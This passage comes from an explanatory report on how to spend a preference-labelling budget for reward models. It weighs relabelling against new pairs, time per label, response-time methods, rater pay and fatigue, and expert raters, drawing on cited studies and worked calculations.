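*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) and *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) found conditions in which relabelling old examples trains a better model than labelling new ones. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) and *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) found that labelling many examples once beat labelling fewer examples several times.

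| Study | What the model learned | Source of label errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Decision trees on 12 data sets | Simulated | Relabelling can win when raters are 60% accurate; new examples can win at 80% |
| Khetan and colleagues | Neural networks on images | Simulated and real | One label per image is best with their method |
| Chen and colleagues | Text models on four language tasks | Real | One label per example always beats a vote of three |
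| Goh and Mueller | An ensemble of decision trees on robot sensor data | Simulated | Relabelling never hurts and appears "vital" above 20% errors |

Part of the conflict comes from how different models treat wrong labels. Suppose a model judges each new pair by copying the label of the most similar old pair. If raters are right 75% of the time, this model cannot do much better than 75%, however many singly labelled pairs it has. With the majority label from three raters on each pair, it can reach about 84%. N(2p − 1)² is the wrong measure for such a model, because the model never averages labels across pairs.

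Decision trees behave somewhat like this because they split the data into ever smaller groups, and a few wrong labels can decide the answer for a small group. In one of the tests by Sheng and colleagues, trees learned to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms using labels that were 60% accurate. Starting from 100 examples, repeatedly relabelling those 100 worked better than adding new ones. The measure predicts the opposite. With 5,100 labels, it gives 204 for one label on each of 5,100 examples and about 73 for 51 labels on each of the 100 examples. When the labels were 80% accurate and the starting set had only 50 examples, adding new examples worked better, since a tree can learn only a limited amount from 50 mushrooms, even with perfect labels.

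Goh and Mueller used an ensemble of trees with default settings, which normally let each tree grow until it fits every training label. This may help explain why errors above 20% did so much harm. They also started with 500 labelled examples and had only 1,500 unlabelled ones to add, far fewer than most preference projects can generate. The two strategies differed in how they chose examples as well as in relabelling. One used Goh and Mueller's own method to choose each example, old or new, while the other chose new examples by a standard measure of the model's uncertainty. The raters in this section's examples are wrong 25% of the time, above the 20% mark, but results from a small set of sensor readings are weak evidence about language models.

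Neural networks can memorise errors too, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that they usually fit correctly labelled examples first. A team that labels each pair once should therefore stop training when accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving. Very noisy labels can still be a problem. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to a standard set of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the errors increased.

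Chen and colleagues ran the test that most closely resembles the choice a labelling team faces, using real disagreements between raters and a fixed budget of 12,000 labels. The scores below are averages over models of different sizes.

| Task | 4,000 examples, vote of three | 12,000 examples, one label | 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them relabelled | 12,000 examples, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
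| Offensive language | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 56.9 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 59.8 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 26.9 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels beat the vote in all 11 combinations of task and model. Reference labels, which exceeded the budget, added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so most of the random errors did little damage. The fourth column is a compromise in which a first model picks out 1,000 suspicious examples and raters label each of them twice more. Its advantage over single labels is small compared with the variation between training runs. (A later section discusses how to choose labels for rechecking.)

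**Learning about raters from single labels.** Whether repeated labels help also depends on the training method. The Dawid-Skene model cannot judge raters when each item has only one label, but a method from Khetan and colleagues can. They train a model on the single labels, treat its predictions as provisional true labels, and estimate each rater's error rates from the mismatches. They then train again with more weight on the labels of reliable raters, and found that two rounds were enough.

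In one simulation, a fifth of the raters were always right and the rest guessed among ten kinds of image. One label per image was best with this method, but with the standard Dawid-Skene approach, results improved as labels per image rose from one to five, even though there were fewer images. Khetan and colleagues also show that for a choice between two options, labelling once is best if raters are at least 82.5% accurate. But they derived this threshold from a bound on the error rather than the error itself, and in their experiments labelling once was also best at much lower accuracies.

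The method has the same weakness as ranking raters by agreement. If most raters prefer invented citations, the model will score them higher too, and a rater who looks up sources will appear unreliable.

**The size of the pool and the price of a pair.** If a team has only 5,000 pairs and can't get more, it has no new pairs to buy. Labelling all 5,000 once scores 1,250, and two further labels on each raise the score to 2,363. Between this case and a free, unlimited supply, the price of a new pair decides. Sheng and colleagues write the total cost as

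cost = price of an unlabelled example × examples + price of a label × labels

When raters are right 75% of the time, a majority vote of three gives more evidence per dollar than single labels if an unlabelled pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label, or $2.60 at the label price used here. The break-even price of a pair is about $1.42 for raters who are right 60% of the time and about $8.54 for those who are right 90% of the time.

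An AI model can write two new answers to an existing prompt for much less than that, so for ordinary prompts the team should normally buy new pairs. Prompts written by specialists cost more. If a doctor who earns $125 an hour takes ten minutes to write a realistic question, the pair costs $20.83 before anyone labels it, as much as ten labels. Three labels per pair then give about 60% more evidence per dollar than one.

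Experiments by Sheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and raters were 60% accurate, voting among five labels per example beat using single labels on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. Keeping the five labels separate, each with a fifth of the weight, worked at least as well as voting.

### Finding the better of two models

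Teams also use labels to test models, for example to choose between two reward models. Neither model trains on these labels, so a wrong one only adds noise to the comparison.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers. They also calculated the exact chances for nearly five billion combinations of accuracies, error rates and smaller budgets, and one label per item was consistently best.

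Suppose one reward model picks the better answer on 80% of pairs and another on 75%, their errors are independent, and the team can afford 1,500 labels from raters who are each right 75% of the time. If the team collects one label on each of 1,500 pairs, the better model scores higher about 95% of the time. With a majority vote of three labels on each of 500 pairs, that falls to about 90%. Only pairs on which the two models disagree affect the result, and 500 pairs include about a third as many of these as 1,500 pairs do.

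The theorem is about ranking models, not measuring their accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of pairs will match 75%-accurate labels on only 65% of pairs (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Label errors lower both models' scores, so the better one still tends to score higher, but neither score is the model's true accuracy. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for teams that need a precise accuracy figure. They make another for cases where unlabelled items are expensive.

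Dorner and Hardt also warn that the result can fail if label errors favour the worse model. Errors that raters share can favour it in this way. For example, two reward models might differ only on pairs with a hidden flaw, where one always picks the sound answer and the other always picks the flawed one. If raters are right on 35% of those pairs, the worse model matches the labels 65% of the time and appears better. Collecting single labels on more pairs makes the wrong result more certain, and so does having several raters vote on each pair. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to learn how raters interpret the task and to adjust the instructions or the choice of raters. That sample would not expose a flaw that every rater missed.

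Repeated labels are more useful when a team wants to know whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a single label cannot show the split. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models using patterns of disagreement from five sets of real ratings. One model gave the same distribution of answers as people did, and the other was partly noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the models apart reliably.

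The comparison of the models used several measures, including accuracy (how often a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer) and the average difference between the model's distribution of answers and the human one. The table gives the smallest successful budget and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Ratings | Accuracy | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
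| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job changes in tweets | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

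For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases, in line with Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The exception had twelve possible labels, and it can take many ratings to establish which of that many is most common. For the spread of opinion, far more than ten ratings per item were best every time.

The largest numbers of ratings per item are impractical. A budget of 250 ratings with 240 per item covers about one item. One item can be enough in a simulation where the worse model adds the same proportion of noise everywhere, but real models do well on some subjects and badly on others. Pandita and colleagues did not test their results on newly collected ratings. Their main finding still matters when raters represent a population, because a majority vote then discards the information the team is paying for.

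### Evidence from reward models

Experiments support the idea that reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In the experiment from the first section, researchers replaced a quarter or half of the labels with arbitrary ones. If half of the arbitrary labels were right by luck, the formula N(2p − 1)² implies that 56% of the original evidence remained after they replaced a quarter of the labels and 25% after they replaced half. Going from a quarter to half therefore removed more than half of the remaining evidence, but it lowered the overall score by less than 0.05. The reasoning score fell by about twice as much, so if a team buys repeated labels at all, it is better to use them on difficult questions than on the whole collection.

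The choice of new pairs matters as well as their number. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, varying the number of labels, their error rate and how they paired answers. Their mathematical analysis supports comparing answers of fairly similar quality, because a tiny error in a lopsided preference becomes a large error in the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 6.9.

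But similar answers are harder to tell apart. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that a rater's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% as the true difference in quality grows, which rules out misleading pairs, on which raters do worse than chance. If moving to closer pairs lowers accuracy from 75% to 60%, each label provides only 16% as much evidence as before, by the measure above. A team has to weigh that loss against the more informative comparison.

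They argue that, for training, a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly and does not need exact scores. This is another reason why random errors are relatively harmless, since they rarely reverse the ranking.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides evidence on a much larger scale, although it concerns curated data instead of repeated votes. It drew on 40 million preference pairs, most of them from existing public collections, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data. They had to use a search engine when a label depended on a factual claim and have code run when it depended on a program. AI models then used these verified labels as examples to label more pairs, for a total of about one million. In the second stage, AI models and reward models filtered the remaining millions without human help.

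One of the resulting reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. The researchers also compared versions of the data and concluded that both the scale of the data and its careful curation contributed to the gains. The benchmark scores alone could not establish this, because the new models also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, including the language models they started from.

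Curation that discards 14 million of 40 million pairs reduces N by 35%. If the original labels were 75% accurate, then by the measure the remaining ones would have to be at least 81% accurate to make up for the loss. The required improvement is smaller if the discarded pairs contain shared errors, because such pairs train the model to repeat the errors.

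## Giving each rater more time

A team can spend its budget on more time per label instead of on relabeling old pairs or labeling new ones. A rater who thinks longer about the same two answers makes fewer random errors. But a rater usually needs to use the extra time to find new evidence to correct an error that most raters share.

### Speed and accuracy in the drift-diffusion model

Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a rater comparing two answers keeps a running balance of evidence that starts at zero. Each moment of thought moves the balance a little, partly at random. The rater picks the better answer if the balance reaches +a first and the worse one if it reaches −a first. The distance a, called the boundary, is higher for a cautious rater. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the balance moves towards the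 better answer. It is large when one answer is plainly better and near zero when the two look equally good.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the standard formulas, in which the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the numbers below are useful as ratios, not as minutes.

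| Boundary | Mean decision time | Right if v = 0.5 | Right if v = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 95% | 5% |

At a drift of 0.5, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 takes 2.1 more units of time and adds 15 percentage points of accuracy. Moving it from 2 to 3 takes another 2.4 units and adds only 7 points.

The drift is negative when the worse answer in a pair looks better. In the painkiller example, the answer with the invented trial reads better, so further thought tends to move the balance towards it, and a more cautious rater is wrong more often.

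The accuracy formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av, so doubling the boundary squares the odds of a right choice. In an earlier example, raters were right on 75% of ordinary pairs and 35% of pairs with a hidden flaw. If they double their boundaries without looking anything up, they are right on 90% and 22%. A majority vote of five gave almost the same result, 89.6% and 23.5%. Longer thought takes less rater time than the vote, because it multiplies decision time by three to four instead of five and the rater reads the answers only once. But like the vote, it makes shared errors more common.

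New evidence can change the drift itself. Suppose the rater searches for the trial, finds nothing, and now has a drift of 1.5 towards the correct answer. With a boundary of 1, the rater is right 95% of the time if the balance is still at zero when the search ends, but only 78% of the time if they were already halfway to choosing the wrong answer. It may therefore help to have raters check sources before they form an opinion.

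### How many flaws a rater finds in a given time

A simple curve describes a rater's search for hidden flaws:

share of flaws found = L × (1 − exp(−b × (t − d)))

Here t is the total time in minutes and d is the time needed to read the answers. L is the share of flaws the rater could ever find, and b is the search speed. The curve assumes that once the rater finishes reading, they have the same chance of finding each findable flaw in every minute of searching.

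Suppose L = 0.5, b = 0.1 per minute and d = 2 minutes, enough to read about 480 words. The last column assumes one flaw in every pair.

| Minutes per pair | Share of flaws found | Flaws found per 100 paid minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 23% | 2.8 |
| 15 | 36% | 2.4 |
| 25 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 |

Under these assumptions, raters find the most flaws for the money when they spend about eight minutes on each pair. In shorter sessions, reading takes up too much of the time, and in longer ones, the rater has already found most of the flaws they can find. A team that needs each label to be right, for example in an audit, has reason to spend well over eight minutes per pair.

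Long answers make short sessions even less productive. The two 400-word answers in the budget example take 3.3 minutes to read, so a rater with five minutes finds only 8% of the flaws, while a rater with 25 minutes still finds 44%.

A team can reduce the reading time per comparison by having one rater make several comparisons about the same text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a book passage and another 1.5 minutes for each comparison of two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison. The three comparisons covered every pairing of three summaries, so they gave less information than three unrelated comparisons could. Three summaries have only six possible orders, which carry at most 2.58 bits of information, compared with 3 bits from three unrelated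 choices.

*PlaylistEval* (2026) also saved reading time, using software that underlined the differences between two similar answers so workers could skip the rest. This suits answers that differ in a few words, but workers who skip the shared text would miss a false claim in it.

More minutes cannot raise L. If the rater cannot recognise a flaw even after finding the right source, the curve levels off below 100%. (The next section looks at non-experts who had half an hour for each question.)

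To estimate L and b, a team can plant flaws and test two time limits, with twice as much search time under the longer one. With two minutes of reading, limits of 12 and 22 minutes leave 10 and 20 minutes for searching. If raters find F₁ of the flaws under the shorter limit and F₂ under the longer one, then

L = F₁² / (2F₁ − F₂)

Shares of 31.6% and 43.2% give L = 0.5. Even with 400 planted flaws at each limit, this estimate could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

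### Experiments that limit people's time

Very fast labels can be good enough when the task is to spot something obvious. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each. The workers pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. They reacted about 0.4 seconds late, after several more images had gone by. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so the researchers could work out from the combined keypresses which images the workers had meant.

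| | Five fast workers | Three workers at their own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Total time per image | 0.5 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Selected images that were right | 97% | 97% |
| Matching images found | 81% | 96% |

Ten fast workers found 96% of the matching images in a fifth of the usual time. The method also worked for deciding whether a short article was about a given topic. Two workers with two seconds per article were about as precise as three who took 14 seconds per article, but they found fewer of the relevant articles.

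Rushing workers failed when they had to notice that something was missing. Asked to press a key for images without a dog, workers caught only 31% of those images at a tenth of a second each, and needed half a second each to catch 90%. Krishna and colleagues explain that people can spot a dog at once but have to scan the whole image to make sure there isn't one. A rater who has to make sure that an answer contains no false claims faces a similar search. Of the matching images that the fast workers missed, 72% were atypical examples, so their mistakes were not purely random.

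Time also helps people reject false statements. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people whether news headlines described real events accurately. Participants first answered within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, then answered again with no time limit or memory task. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. Based on the regression estimates, the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the memory task.

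A comparison group answered only once, with no time limit. On politically neutral headlines, this group told true from false better than the first group did even in its second round. The hurried first answer seems to have influenced the final one, as the drift-diffusion model predicts for a rater who already leans one way. A labelling team should therefore be careful about asking for a quick choice first and a considered one afterwards.

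In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited reading time but not rating time. For two weeks, 110 people received news items on their phones, some of which GPT-4 had rewritten to include false information, and rated each item's accuracy from 1 to 5. In a random half of the trials, the item disappeared after seven seconds. This limit raised the average rating of false items by 0.22 points and did not significantly change the rating of true ones. The gap between the two shrank by about a quarter, even though people had unlimited time to decide on a rating.

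Time can also change the standard people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording of the rule than people who had to answer within four seconds. If the same holds for labelling, raters with more time may follow the written instructions more literally. Their labels could then differ from those of faster raters even on pairs where nobody made a mistake.

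None of these experiments used preference pairs or gave participants half an hour to look things up. They support the claim that a few seconds is too short to catch false statements, but they don't show whether a team should pay raters for five minutes or 25.

### Raters who can take as long as they like

Raters may search only briefly even when they have no time limit. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in summaries of long passages. Another worker had deliberately hidden a serious flaw in some of the summaries. The raters earned an hourly wage and had no time limit. Their instructions were to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

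The raters found the hidden flaw in only 27% of cases. Casper and colleagues summarize the study as showing that raters missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

The raters did not use much of that time. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters averaged 6.3 minutes per summary. The passages in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long and would take six to twelve minutes just to read. The instructions also told raters to read only as much as they needed. The result is therefore strong evidence that raters stop too early when they choose how long to spend, but weaker evidence about what they would find if they spent half an hour.

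Raters did better without spending extra time when they also saw eight criticisms written by an AI model. With this help, they found the hidden flaw in 45% of cases. In the earlier version, they again took 6.3 minutes on average. The workers who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the help did not noticeably increase false alarms. In terms of the curve, it raised b, L or both. But the model had learned from criticisms by the same pool of raters, so it may also have learned to miss some of the same flaws.

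The researchers had first tried the same kind of help with comparisons between answers. It made raters faster, but criticisms written by the model improved accuracy by no more than chance could explain. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people, so the test could not detect flaws that most of the five missed. (A later section deals with raters who have little time and face a model that has learned to convince them.)

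### Why logged times mislead

Most labelling software records how long each label takes, but comparing slow labels with fast ones is an unreliable way to find out how much extra time helps, because hard pairs take longer. The drift-diffusion model illustrates this problem for two raters and two kinds of pair.

| | Easy pair (v = 1.5) | Hard pair (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rater (a = 1) | 95% right, 0.6 units of time | 60% right, 1.0 units |
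| Careful rater (a = 2) | 99.8% right, 1.3 units | 69% right, 3.8 units |

On both easy and hard pairs, the careful rater takes longer and is right more often. But both raters take longer on hard pairs and are right less often on them. If a team pools all the labels, the slowest group of labels is 69% correct and the fastest is 95% correct, which could persuade a manager that raters should work faster.

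To measure how much extra time helps, a team has to assign time limits to pairs at random. Smaller effects take more labels to detect. The team needs about 28 planted flaws under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 45% in the share found. It needs about 1,100 labels under each limit to have the same chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%.

Logged times also depend on how researchers treat breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) removed every pause longer than 30 seconds and found that 21 people judging chatbot conversations took an average of just under a minute per judgement. That rule makes sense for breaks, but it could also delete the time a rater spends reading a source in another window. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instead dropped unusually long times and found an average of about seven minutes for a plain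 choice between two long answers. The tasks also differed, so the sevenfold gap doesn't measure how careful the raters were.

Very short rating times are more informative than longer ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. One person's median time was 418 seconds per pair and another's was 108. Finishing 900 words in 108 seconds requires reading 500 words a minute, about twice the ordinary speed, and leaves no time for the ratings. The researchers kept one very fast rater's labels, partly because the rater's pace stayed steady, but acknowledged that their checks did not rule out careless labels. A steady pace is weak evidence of care, since a person can skim every pair at the same speed.

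In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair of answers, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Ten seconds may be enough if one answer is plainly off topic, but nobody can read two long answers and check a source in that time.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed using response times to learn more from each choice. In the drift-diffusion model, a large difference in quality leads to a fast decision, so a quick pick suggests a strong preference. The two formulas above combine into a simple rule:

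v / a = average choice / average decision time

where a choice counts as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other.

The rule is most useful when nearly everyone chooses the same answer. With a boundary of 1, raters pick the better answer 98.2% of the time at a drift of 2 and 99.97% of the time at a drift of 4. From the choices alone, a team would need hundreds of labels to tell these pairs apart. The mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.25 respectively, so a team that also timed the choices could identify the stronger preference with far fewer labels.

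In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that this advantage grows with the strength of the preferences. As preferences get stronger, the error in a reward model's scores can grow exponentially if the model learns only from choices, but grows far more slowly if it also learns from response times. Their tests used simulated data and preferences between images. They note that for text, the time people need to take in a question can depend on the text itself. A slow choice between two long answers may only reflect how much there was to read.

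Response times can also help when raters legitimately disagree. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards it. With a boundary of 1, about 52% of the votes go to A, although the average preference favours B. The choices alone do not reveal this, but B's supporters decide about twice as fast. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable weighting of response times recovers the average preference even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The main result assumes that all raters share the same boundary. If B's supporters decide quickly because they are hasty, the method could overestimate how strongly they prefer B.

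*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. The method sorts each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It never compares times between raters, who may read at different speeds. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

Results on real data are mixed. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real choices between rewards at different times, and it estimated the average preference more accurately than a method that used only the choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also reported gains in simulations based on three real data sets. But when Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a data set of ratings of language model answers, response times did not help. They suggest that the raters' extra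 tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the link between time and preference. Their method did work when they replaced response time with agreement among the four raters of each pair. It then scored 3 percentage points higher than ordinary training on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match it. However, four labels per pair cost more than recording a response time, and the method gives the largest score gaps to unanimous pairs, including those on which all four raters made the same mistake.

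Even where it works, recording response times can't replace paying for more rater time, because it extracts more information from a choice without adding to what the rater knew. It can make matters worse on a pair with a hidden flaw. Raters who are fooled by a fluent answer may choose it quickly, and the method then treats their shared error as a strong preference. A rater who spends 20 minutes establishing that a cited trial does not exist appears to have hardly any preference. A team that uses response times should exclude time spent checking sources, or leave out pairs that need checking.

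### Timers, piece rates and fatigue

How raters are paid affects how long they search. In the budget example, a label that takes five minutes costs $2.08. If the team pays that amount for each label, a rater who finishes in two and a half minutes earns $50 an hour, and one who spends 25 minutes earns $5 an hour. On the search curve above, the first rater finds 2% of the flaws and the second finds 45%. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but the raters in Saunders and colleagues' study were paid by the hour and still stopped early.

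Krishna and colleagues note that online platforms often refuse to pay for wrong answers, which makes workers slow and careful even on easy items. In the drift-diffusion model, this penalty raises the boundary, which is the amount of evidence a rater needs before answering. But a team can penalise only the errors it detects. If it checks answers by agreement between raters, a rater's safest strategy is to choose the answer that others will probably choose.

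A timer that cuts off every task at the same point wastes time. At a drift of 0.5, a rater with a boundary of 2 takes 3.0 units of time on average and is right 88% of the time. If the same rater has to spend exactly that long on every pair and then choose the answer that is ahead, accuracy falls to 81%, because the rater can no longer finish clear cases early and save the time for close ones. For the same money, a team could set a total for a batch, such as four hours for ten pairs, and let raters divide it themselves. The team would still need a way to make sure they spend it on the difficult pairs.

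A minimum time has a different weakness, because the rater can simply wait for the button to unlock. It is better to ask for a product of the search, such as a link to each source the rater checked. *PlaylistEval* required workers to write at least 20 words of explanation before submitting a choice. Such requirements need not add much time. In the study of text spans, raters took 455 seconds per pair to mark the passages they liked and disliked, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took for a plain choice. The researchers turned the marks into an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, although pairs from the same two answers partly repeat each other.

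In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people explained their reasoning aloud after choosing, which added about five minutes per item. Such explanations help in understanding a judgement, but a rater who has already chosen may only defend the choice. A team that wants the extra minutes to improve the label should ask raters for their evidence before they choose.

Easy attention checks catch raters who click at random, but a rater who reads both answers attentively and never looks up a source will pass them all. *PlaylistEval*, for example, mixed in 10% trivial questions and discarded all the work of anyone who failed one.

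Long sessions may also make raters less effective. Casper and colleagues list declining attention among the causes of simple mistakes. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), researchers have documented the effects of time on task in other crowd work, but no earlier study had examined them for preference labels. A team that pays for 25 minutes per pair therefore cannot assume that raters will search the last pair of the day as well as the first. If tiredness halves the search speed in the earlier example, a rater finds 34% of the flaws in 25 minutes instead of 45%.

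A tired rater can keep the same pace but notice less, so timing raters may not reveal the decline. The team can plant flaws at random points in the working day and compare how many each rater finds early and late. If raters find fewer after three hours, the team can shorten the shifts and spread the same paid hours over more days.

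## Paying for more skilled raters

Extra time helps only with flaws that a rater can recognise. A general rater may open the right medical paper and still not notice that an answer misreads it. A team can instead pay for raters who would notice, but "skill" covers several abilities that reduce different errors and differ widely in price.

### Four kinds of skill

Subject knowledge lets a rater recognise a false claim or understand the source that refutes it. Training on the instructions gives raters a common standard, for example on whether a missing safety warning counts against an answer. Careful raters read both answers to the end and rarely click the wrong button. Raters skilled at checking claims routinely trace citations, run programs or redo calculations.

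The costs below come on top of the $2.08 for a five-minute label at $25 an hour.

| Skill | Errors it mainly reduces | How a team buys it | Extra cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Shared errors on specialist content | Higher wages | $8.33 at $125 an hour, $18.75 at $250 |
| Knowledge of the instructions | Errors from mistaken or differing standards | Paid training | About $0.10 |
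| Carefulness | Random errors | Screening and test questions | About $0.20 |
| Ability to check claims | Shared errors that a source or a program can expose | Some training and much more time | About $8.33 for 20 more minutes |

The training figure is based on a four-hour paid course for each rater, with the cost spread over 1,000 labels. The carefulness figure is based on making one label in ten a test question with a known answer. Both cost so little that a team should normally pay for them first. But careful raters who follow the instructions can still all believe that an invented clinical trial is real. To correct that error, the team has to pay for raters who know the subject or for fact-checking.

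The search curve from the previous section helps compare those two purchases, where L is the share of flaws a rater could ever find and b is the search speed. Practice at checking claims mainly raises b, while subject knowledge can raise both. Suppose a general rater costs $25 an hour and has L = 0.5 and b = 0.1 per minute, while an expert costs $125 an hour and has L = 0.9 and b = 0.3 per minute. Suppose also that both need 3.3 minutes to read the two answers.

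| Cost per pair | General rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| $5.21 | 12.5 minutes, finds 30% of flaws | 2.5 minutes, too short to read both answers |
| $10.42 | 25 minutes, finds 44% | 5 minutes, finds 35% |
| $20.83 | 50 minutes, finds 50% | 10 minutes, finds 78% |

Reading alone costs $6.94 in expert time, so paying an expert for a rushed review is poor value. With ten minutes, the expert finds more flaws than the general rater could in any amount of time.

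### Where experts do much better

GPQA tests how far time and a search engine can replace subject knowledge. Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to resist web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified in retrospect.

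If people either know an answer or guess at random, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% means they knew 53%. Voting would not have closed the gap. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the right answer could not have won a majority of the non-experts' votes on those questions.

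GPQA probably overstates the advantage of experts in ordinary labelling, because its writers aimed for questions that non-experts couldn't answer even with a search engine. Few users ask such questions, and a non-expert with half an hour can find out that a cited trial doesn't exist. The Diamond subset exaggerates the gap further, since the researchers selected questions that experts tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong.

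Experts and crowds also judged translations differently. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated leading systems from a 2020 translation competition whose organisers had relied on crowd workers. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked each error and graded its severity. They ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd and clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some automatic metrics also did better than the crowd workers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of skill, because the professionals also used a more detailed method.

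*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared English teachers with Mechanical Turk workers as raters of stories, which have no single correct version. The teachers rated stories by people higher than stories by a language model of the time. The workers failed to tell them apart, even after strict screening, but their judgements improved when they saw a human story and a model's story side by side. Preference labelling always shows two answers together, so general raters may do better at it than at scoring one story at a time.

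A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for models that judge answers about images. For mathematics and 30 college subjects, the researchers used answer keys to select AI answers with the correct final result, then asked three experts per answer, hired at $250 an hour, whether the reasoning was also sound. The experts found flaws in so many that the researchers discarded 40% of the samples. The answers came from models available in December 2024, so the share may differ for current models. No general raters judged the same answers for comparison.

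### Where several ordinary raters match an expert

On simple tasks, a few labels from low-paid workers can replace one from an expert. In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The tasks included rating the emotions in a news headline and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the emotion ratings, an average of four workers per headline matched the quality of one expert.

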